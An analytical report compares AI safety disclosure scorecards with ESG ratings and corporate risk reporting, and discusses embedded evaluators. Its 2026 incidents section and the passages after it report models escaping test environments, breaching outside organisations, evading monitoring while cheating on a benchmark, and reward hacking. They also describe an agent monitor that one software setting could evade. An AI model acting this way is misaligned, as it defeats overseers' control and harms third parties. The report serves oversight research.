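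Ranking Digital Rights scores technology companies on their published policies on governance, free expression and privacy. Its researchers divide each indicator into elements that earn full, partial or no credit, and leave out those that don't apply. A company can earn credit for publishing how it handles government demands for user data, though outsiders often can't check whether its staff follow the policy. Its checklist is a closer model for scoring AI safety disclosures than most accounting indices are, because the items come from human rights standards rather than from what investors want to know.

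### Ratings that disagree

Investors can buy ESG ratings, which reduce a company's environmental, social and governance record to a single figure. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Agreement was lowest on governance, where the average correlation was 0.30. Governance is also a large part of AI safety frameworks.

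To find out why the agencies disagreed, the researchers sorted their 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined them. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency includes lobbying and another doesn't | 38% |
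| Weight | Both include lobbying, but it counts for more in one rating | 6% |

Two agencies could easily agree on weights, but this would remove little of their disagreement. To remove more, they would have to agree on what evidence to use for each category, which is much harder.

Part of the measurement problem is a halo effect. An agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. Expert panels such as the AI Safety Index's may be prone to the same effect, since one reviewer can grade a company in several domains. Narrow questions give a scorer less opportunity to let one judgment influence another.

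Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 99%, partly because they all concern the probability of default. Berg (2025), in a short piece also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) nevertheless find useful information in them, especially about the relationship between ESG scores and stock returns.

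### When disclosure changes what companies do

The best evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from mandatory reporting of specific quantities. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Downar and co-authors of a British rule that required listed companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. This comparison helps rule out Europe-wide trends, but not other changes that affected only Britain.

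*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. It also describes a less encouraging case, in which studies had linked US companies' disclosures of cybersecurity risk with later breaches. That link weakened after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance in 2011, because companies then disclosed the risk regardless of how exposed they were.

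These cases suggest that the effect of a disclosure rule depends on what companies have to report. Tonnes of emissions and numbers of injuries let readers compare companies and embarrass the worst of them. A statement that a risk exists doesn't let them do either, especially once every company has to make it. California's rule that developers describe their "approach" to ten topics is closer to the cybersecurity guidance than to the emissions rule.

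### AI risk in annual reports

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 UK companies. The share of reports that named AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports included anything substantive about it.

To count as substantive, a passage had to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. The researchers' example is a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a given date. Boilerplate, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business", was at the other extreme. Most reports that mentioned AI risk (78.5%) fell in between, naming an area such as regulation without explaining how it might harm the company or what the company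 was doing about it.

The 4.3% is slightly low because each report gets the grade that its risk passages received most often, so a report with one substantive passage and three middling ones doesn't count as substantive. The 41.2% may be slightly high, because the language model flagged nearly a fifth more risk passages than there really were in a sample checked by a single human annotator. Neither point comes close to explaining a gap of 37 percentage points. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may have immature processes for managing AI risk, may fear liability if they are specific, or may mention AI mainly to reassure regulators, and that hedged language about new risks may simply be the norm in annual reports.

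A company's size and listing also affect what it reports. AI risk appeared in 57.8% of reports by companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market, but in only 6.4% of reports by companies on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies, which has lighter governance rules. Cerf found in 1961 that companies with more assets disclosed more.

Saeri and colleagues searched more widely, through 539 annual reports, policies and other documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. To acknowledge a risk, a company only had to recognise that it existed or was relevant, but 32 of the 100 largest acknowledged none.

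Thirteen of those 100 companies develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. They acknowledged 8.1 risks on average, compared with 2.9 across all 100. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek weren't in the sample because they aren't publicly listed, so these figures don't describe the frontier developers as a group.

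Some of the low figures may also reflect how the researchers searched and coded. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all have safety frameworks, which are largely about dangerous capabilities. The researchers counted only four of the 100 largest companies as acknowledging that risk, so they must have left out at least one of these five. Their search may have missed its framework, or the coders may have put the relevant passages under weapons and cyberattacks, a risk that 35 companies acknowledged.

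The broader pattern is better supported. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts considered most severe (rank correlation −0.16, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.28). Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some action to reduce AI risks, but they rarely linked an action to a particular risk. The Transparency Index has an item on this link.

### Incidents that no filing anticipated

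Neither study can show whether companies disclose the risks that later cause harm. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this with US securities filings, in which companies must disclose their material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares.

The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and identified the companies that had provided or deployed each system. For 1,901 incidents, one of those companies had filed reports with the SEC both before and after the harm began. Language models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, and they agreed closely with a human coder on samples of each. In half of these incidents (950), the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

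Two incidents involving Google show how the matching worked. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed that type of risk, so the incident counts as covered. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet had not disclosed that type of harm in any filing, so the incident counts as missed.

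The share of incidents covered depends mostly on who bears the harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of social harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Large companies disclose many types of risk, so some matches would happen by chance. To estimate how many, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. With random matching, companies would have disclosed the risk type beforehand for 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. They actually did so for 62% and 1%, so chance can't explain why they so rarely disclosed the risk of social harms beforehand.

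The overall figure of one half is less firm, because the uncovered share of incidents falls to 42% when risks are grouped into seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counts as coverage. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. Disclosure has also improved, and the uncovered share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But coverage of social harms has hardly changed, and 96% of those since the start of 2024 remain uncovered.

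Companies rarely report that a harm has happened, even when they have disclosed the risk of it. They reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents themselves. In Britain, Jaworski and Sutton found that only four of the 9,821 reports they studied described an actual incident caused by AI. Companies use risk sections to warn investors about what might happen, so these sections are a poor source of information about past incidents.

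### Which features carry over

| Feature | Ordinary corporate reporting | Frontier AI developers | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common items | Shared lists, with additions for each industry | Similar products and similar severe risks | Yes |
| Inapplicable items | The accounts usually show what applies | The answer may depend on unpublished tests | With changes |
| Materiality to investors | Determines much of what companies report | The worst harms may fall on other people | No |
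| Settled units | Money, injuries, tonnes of emissions | None for dangerous capabilities or safeguards | No, for the most important items |
| Outside assurance | Auditors check the accounts | No standardised audits so far | With changes |
| Annual timing | One main report a year | New models arrive throughout the year | With changes |
| Number of companies | Hundreds or thousands | About a dozen | Yes for close reading, no for statistics |

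A common list suits frontier developers even better than it suits companies in general. Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a small core of AI risks, plus further risks that depend on their sector and their role in developing or using AI. A bank, for example, would report on AI-enabled cyberattacks, as every large company would, and also on fraud because of its sector. Frontier developers largely share a sector and a role, so almost all their items can be the same. The severity of each risk is a better guide to choosing those items than what companies already report, because a list based on existing reports would have plenty on discrimination and little on misalignment.

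Inapplicable items cause more trouble. Readers can normally tell from an annual report whether a company has a pension scheme, but they may not be able to tell from a system card whether a model is dangerous enough to need a particular safeguard, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. One remedy comes from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Saeri and colleagues, it requires a company to list every control and justify in writing why it includes or excludes each one. A scorer could adopt a similar rule, removing an item only if the developer had published a justification for excluding it and scoring it zero otherwise. The justification could still be wrong, but outsiders could challenge it.

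Materiality to investors is the wrong test for severe risks. If a company worth $1 trillion had to pay for $1 billion of property damage, California's threshold for a catastrophe, its shareholders would lose about 0.1% of their investment. Supporters of the investor test reply that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Allmendinger and colleagues find support for this for some harms, but hardly any for harms spread across society, which rarely give any one person a legal claim. They favour *double materiality*, under which companies must also report risks to the people their activities affect. Ranking Digital Rights already assesses companies without the investor test.

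Regulators could also use fines to make investors care about more harms. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, which shareholders would notice far more than California's $1 million. But even heavy fines only apply to harms that a regulator can prove, and a fine imposed after a catastrophe would come too late.

The lack of agreed units is harder to fix. Climate reporting has an international accounting system, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which separates a company's direct emissions from the indirect emissions of what it buys and sells. Nothing similar exists for a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, since percentages on different biology tests aren't comparable. Some useful facts do have units, such as computing power, energy use and the number of days testers had before release, but a checklist limited to these would miss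 most of what makes a model dangerous.

Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose standardising ESG ratings because this would lock in an imperfect measure, discourage research on better ones and give companies a target to manipulate. The argument is at least as strong for AI, where tests go out of date quickly. It makes more sense for regulators to standardise what developers report about each test, as STREAM does, than to impose an official scale. Readers could then interpret the results in different ways.

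Outside assurance can transfer to AI, but ordinary auditing provides less of it than people may assume. British auditors examine a company's accounts and confirm that the section describing its main risks is consistent with them. That doesn't establish that the company's AI controls exist or work. An AI auditor would need access to models, test results and internal decisions, and an agreed standard to judge them against. Companies pay the agencies that rate their credit, so they may be able to shop around for a better rating. Investors pay for ESG ratings, which avoids that problem. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor could also shop around, so rules on auditors' independence are essential.

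Annual reports are also slow. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but Jaworski and Sutton found AI risk in only 9.8% of the reports published in 2023, most of which covered financial years that had ended in 2022. The share rose to 30.4% in 2024. If a developer released models at random times through the year, replaced each one after three months and reported once a year, three-quarters of its models would already have a successor when the report appeared. US securities law partly addresses this delay with Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between their regular filings. SB 53 likewise requires separate reports on new models and serious incidents, in addition to the yearly review of the framework.

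The small number of developers makes some of the work easier. Human scorers can read a dozen frameworks in full, which nobody could do with 9,821 annual reports. But it rules out most of the statistical tests that accounting researchers use to find out whether their scores mean anything. The smallest correlation that a standard test can distinguish from zero is

r = t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where n is the number of companies and t is a cutoff of roughly 2 (more precisely, 2.23 for 12 companies and 1.98 for 122). With Botosan's 122 companies, a correlation of 0.18 is enough. With 12, it has to be 0.58, and that is before allowing for differences in size or business model. A moderate link between checklist scores and safer conduct could therefore exist without anyone being able to detect it. Adding smaller AI companies would increase the sample, but most of them don't face the risks that safety frameworks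 cover. With so few developers, it's more informative to follow individual promises and check whether each company did what it said.

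## What the scoring exercises share and where they disagree

At least eight projects have measured what AI developers disclose about safety. For one of them, the scorecard AI Lab Watch (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman rated seven companies on what they were publicly known to be doing about extreme risks.

| Exercise | What it scores | Items | Scale | Weights | Scorers | What companies contribute | Agreement |
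|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Transparency reports | 100 | Binary | Equal | Two team members | Seven of 13 wrote reports, and companies could answer draft scores | 89.4% |
| White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Anything the company had published | 30 | Binary | Equal | Two researchers | Public documents only | 75.6% |
| Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety frameworks | 65 | Seven levels, 0–100% | Set by the authors | One for each initial score, then two reviewers | Public documents only | Not measured |
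| STREAM | System cards, one test at a time | Up to 23 of 28 | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Equal | Usually two of three authors | Comments on draft findings | Not reported |
| AI Transparency Atlas | System cards and other web pages | 23 or 36 | Apparently all or nothing | Set by the authors | Three language models | Public documents only | Not reported |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Policies, conduct and test results | 37 | Letter grades in six domains | Domains equal, indicators left to each reviewer | Seven experts | Five of nine answered a survey | Not published |
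| AI Lab Watch | Public information on safety practices | Criteria in seven categories | Percentages | Set by the author | One person | Public documents only | Not applicable |
| Silent revision rate (Zhu) | Changes between versions of a framework | 710 commitments | Announced, partially announced or silent | Equal | One researcher, with Claude models | Public documents only | Alpha of about 0.6 on whether a change was announced |

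Most of the evidence in every row comes from the companies, so they largely control what the scorers can see. Only three of the projects published an agreement figure.

The exercises also borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute takes its safety framework indicators, and some of the evidence for them, from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind Stelling and colleagues' study. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. Agreement among these three is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

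### Meta and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and report that AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. They attribute the difference to having read only safety frameworks, while other assessments also count research and system cards. Readers can check this explanation against AI Lab Watch's category scores. The table uses the July 2025 version of AI Lab Watch, in which DeepMind had 21%.

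| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | DeepMind's lead in the total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
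| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 100% | 21% | 5% | 16 |

Risk assessment and safety research account for 70% of the gap. Both categories mostly reward things a company has done, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or publishing research, which a scorer who reads only frameworks would miss. DeepMind leads in all seven categories, so it would stay ahead under any weights. In a later update, Stein-Perlman seems to have cut DeepMind's research score to 52%, which is enough to lower its overall score from 21% to the 20% that Stelling and colleagues report.

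The choice of items helps explain why Meta does much better with Stelling and colleagues. Their items include modelling how a risk could lead to harm and monitoring models after release, and Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on both. It sets out threat scenarios for each catastrophe it covers and earns 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the 12 companies. DeepMind's framework loses points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

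Meta's one-point lead means very little, however. Stelling and colleagues average four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (mainly the measures that limit a risk) and governance. The average is 21.25% for Meta and 20.5% for DeepMind. Raising a company's score from 25% to 50% on just one item, about pausing development, adds 0.8 points, which is enough to close that gap. The order would also reverse if risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter. So ordinary scoring error could explain which company comes out ahead in SaferAI's study, but the gap in AI Lab Watch's scores is much larger, mainly because they measure something different.

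The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index supports this reading. Meta trails DeepMind by one grade step on safety frameworks (C- against C) but by a full letter on risk assessment (D+ against C+), where reviewers look at the tests a company has run.

The exact size of AI Lab Watch's gap still depends on one person's judgement. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it had so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed a lot of real information that more conservative alternatives would lose. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Any total that averages such different things is hard to interpret, but the category scores are useful for finding where two companies differ.

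Four exercises with numerical scores cover the same five developers:

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, Winter 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 2.67 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 2.31 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the last column) | 20% | 21% | 2.08 | 41 |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 1.10 | 31 |
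| xAI | 16% | 3% | 1.17 | 14 |

Anthropic leads in every column, but the order of the others varies. OpenAI's framework scores almost as high as Anthropic's, but OpenAI falls behind DeepMind in AI Lab Watch, which gives DeepMind more credit for research and planning. OpenAI also trails Google in the Transparency Index, where most questions aren't about safety. xAI comes last in three columns but reaches about 80% in the AI Transparency Atlas, probably because the Atlas gives credit more easily.

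Scores on nearly the same checklist can also change within months. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) gave Meta 33% and DeepMind 17%, on criteria with the same structure as SaferAI's. For risk identification, Stelling and colleagues later gave Meta 23% and DeepMind 22%. Some of the change may come from revised frameworks, but at least one criterion in the wider checklist also became stricter. The institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) checked whether a company had defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for "most" risks, while Stelling and colleagues check whether it has done so for "all" of them.

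### Gaps that recur and gaps that don't

Almost every exercise that covers independent scrutiny finds it weak. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of 12 developers 0% for involving internal auditors. Only two of 13 companies earned the Transparency Index's point for naming outsiders who evaluated the model before deployment, and the AI Safety Index found no independent review of the safety evaluations for any company's current model. These exercises rely on different evidence, so a single badly worded item or careless search is unlikely to explain the pattern.

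Developers are also vague about what would change their decisions. Every framework scores below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and none of the three system cards reviewed against STREAM explained which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Seven of 13 companies did earn the Transparency Index's point for risk thresholds, but any published threshold qualifies.

For security, the size of the gap depends on how much the checklist requires. Eight of 13 companies pass the Transparency Index's item on describing how they protect against model theft. AI Lab Watch scores companies on whether they are preparing to withstand the most capable state attackers, and gives none of them more than 5%.

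Other gaps each appear mainly under one checklist. Stelling and colleagues find that no developer scores above 10% for processes to discover kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. Most frameworks track only two to four named areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so this gap could be serious even though other exercises hardly cover it. Wan and colleagues find that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. A model that has already seen the answers can get an inflated score, so readers learn less from a system card without this disclosure.

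*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also reports that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earn no points for basic information such as a model's size and architecture. These details matter to researchers, but much less to someone who wants to know whether a safeguard works.

Some of the apparent agreement comes from shared criteria. Stelling and colleagues give the median developer 0% for having an executive risk officer, and the AI Safety Index recommends that DeepMind appoint one. Because the index uses SaferAI's indicators, its recommendation adds little independent evidence that the role matters.

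### The 2026 incidents as a test

The incidents of 2026 seem to suggest that scores do not track conduct closely, since some of the highest-scoring developers had serious failures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes cases at three developers in which models reached outside systems during testing. In OpenAI's Hugging Face attack, the agents also evaded monitoring. Anthropic's models reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained access to three organisations' systems. One of Meta's models reportedly compromised another company in a similar way. These developers rank first, second and fourth out of 12 in SaferAI's study, and hold the same places among the nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index.

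However, the public only hears about an incident if a company runs a test, the model gets out, and someone notices and discloses it. Leaving aside disclosures by victims, the expected number of known incidents is

R = n × p × d × q

where n is the number of test runs, p the probability that a model escapes in any one run, d the probability that the company notices, and q the probability that it tells the public. Suppose company A runs 1,000 tests with an escape probability of 0.1%, notices 80% of escapes and discloses all of those. Company B runs 100 tests with an escape probability of 1%, notices 20% of escapes and discloses half of those. Both can expect one escape, but company A's expected number of known incidents is 0.8 and company B's is 0.1. Company B is ten times as careless per test and looks eight times safer.

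The numbers are invented, but leading developers do test and disclose more than most of their competitors. Their models are also more capable, and so more likely to escape. Even these developers miss some escapes; Anthropic's incidents, for example, initially went undetected.

The scores also relied on earlier evidence, and containing a model during a test was at most a small part of any total. Stelling and colleagues scored what frameworks promised, and the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence before these incidents became public. The closest category is AI Lab Watch's on scheming, which covers whether a company could catch models that subvert its controls, especially when it uses them internally. No company scored above 8% in that category. Those low scores across the industry were a better warning than any company's rank, whether or not the models involved were scheming.

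The incidents therefore don't refute the scores, but they count against treating a high rank as evidence that a company has its internal testing under control. They also can't show that the scores are valid, because nobody has published how many tests the incidents came from.

Independent tests of how models behave depend less on what companies choose to report. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results from the AI safety startup Gray Swan. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. This fits their lead in SaferAI's study. The reward-hacking rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were the best at resisting prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in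 material the model reads.

A model's behaviour in tests also differs from its developer's conduct. An OpenAI model had the lowest reward-hacking rate, at 0.8%, but earlier OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Former staff can provide evidence that isn't in any document. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as writing that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem lies in their culture as well as their rules. This is one person's judgement, but he knew both the documents and the company. Mowshowitz thinks the system card for GPT-6 Astra, much of which Robinson wrote, itself reveals serious problems. A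 scorer could rightly give such a card high marks for disclosing them.

### Writing to the checklist

A company can raise its score without changing what it does. It can publish its existing practices, which is usually what the scorers want, or it can add sentences that commit it to very little.

Stelling and colleagues calculate a peer ceiling, the score of an imagined company that matched the top scorer on each item. It is 54%, three times the median of 18%, and they take this as a sign that much better frameworks are feasible. But the median company could also reach 54% just by copying its competitors' wording, which would raise its governance score from 20% to 75%. The copied promises would still have some value where a regulator can enforce them, as in California.

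xAI shows how much one kind of wording can earn. In July 2025 it scored 57% for setting a risk tolerance, compared with 7% for Anthropic. The largest difference was on expressing the tolerance at least partly in numbers, for which xAI got 75% and none of the other four companies got more than 10%. At the time, AI Lab Watch gave xAI 3% overall. This doesn't show that xAI was trying to game a checklist, only that a figure on paper can earn many points at a company with little other visible safety work.

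Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. SaferAI then scored that framework third out of 12, ahead of those from Meta, DeepMind and Microsoft. The score doesn't show whether SaferAI's advice made the framework better or helped G42 include the sentences that SaferAI rewards.

Companies do respond to being scored. Wan and colleagues report that some developed internal processes for preparing their 2024 transparency reports, and that about half the points AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer received were for newly disclosed information. The largest developers seem less eager. Five of them finished in the middle of the 2025 index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. There is almost no evidence on whether companies' practices changed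 along with their documents, because none of the eight exercises observed those practices before and after.

Some scoring designs are harder to game than others. An item that requires a dated report, the code for a test or a redacted sample question is harder to satisfy with empty wording, and a penalty for "may" makes vague promises less useful. Changing the questions makes it harder to prepare answers in advance but also makes editions harder to compare, as with the 2025 Transparency Index. Expert reviewers who use no fixed weights are also harder to write for, but outsiders can't reproduce their grades.

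Zhu's measure has a different advantage, because a company can most easily lower its silent revision rate by listing every change it makes, which is what readers need. Checklists work best when the easiest way to score well is to do what the scorers want. But none of these designs can establish that a statement about internal practice is true.

### What evaluators inside a company can check

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees doing similar work. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, as inspectors already do in nuclear power and banking.

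Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We monitor our internal agents for harmful behaviour." Someone scoring the document can check only whether the sentence is there and how specific it is. An embedded evaluator could find out which activity the monitor covers, try to get harmful behaviour past it, and check whether anyone reviewed the alerts. Charnock and colleagues also propose that evaluators test whether agents can bypass the restrictions on them, and look for deception and similar behaviour throughout a model's development.

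The first trial found a flaw that no scorer could have found from documents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents. METR found that changing one software setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, so that anyone was much less likely to monitor that activity. According to METR, the flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic didn't know about the flaw, so a framework could have described the monitoring system truthfully and in detail without mentioning it.

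Evaluators on site can also ask for what is missing. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, they asked how the company had compiled the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of transcripts. But they had only six days, couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

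Embedded evaluators can also test models earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is correct.

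Checklists and embedded assessments could be used together. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A checklist that rewards precise wording would give evaluators more claims to test.

The public still has to trust the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it has started giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued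 in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

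Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would control the text and tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. They also mention that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published, which might persuade more companies to take part. But if companies could stop unfavourable reports, the published ones would make the industry look safer than it is, and readers would again be relying on what companies chose to disclose.
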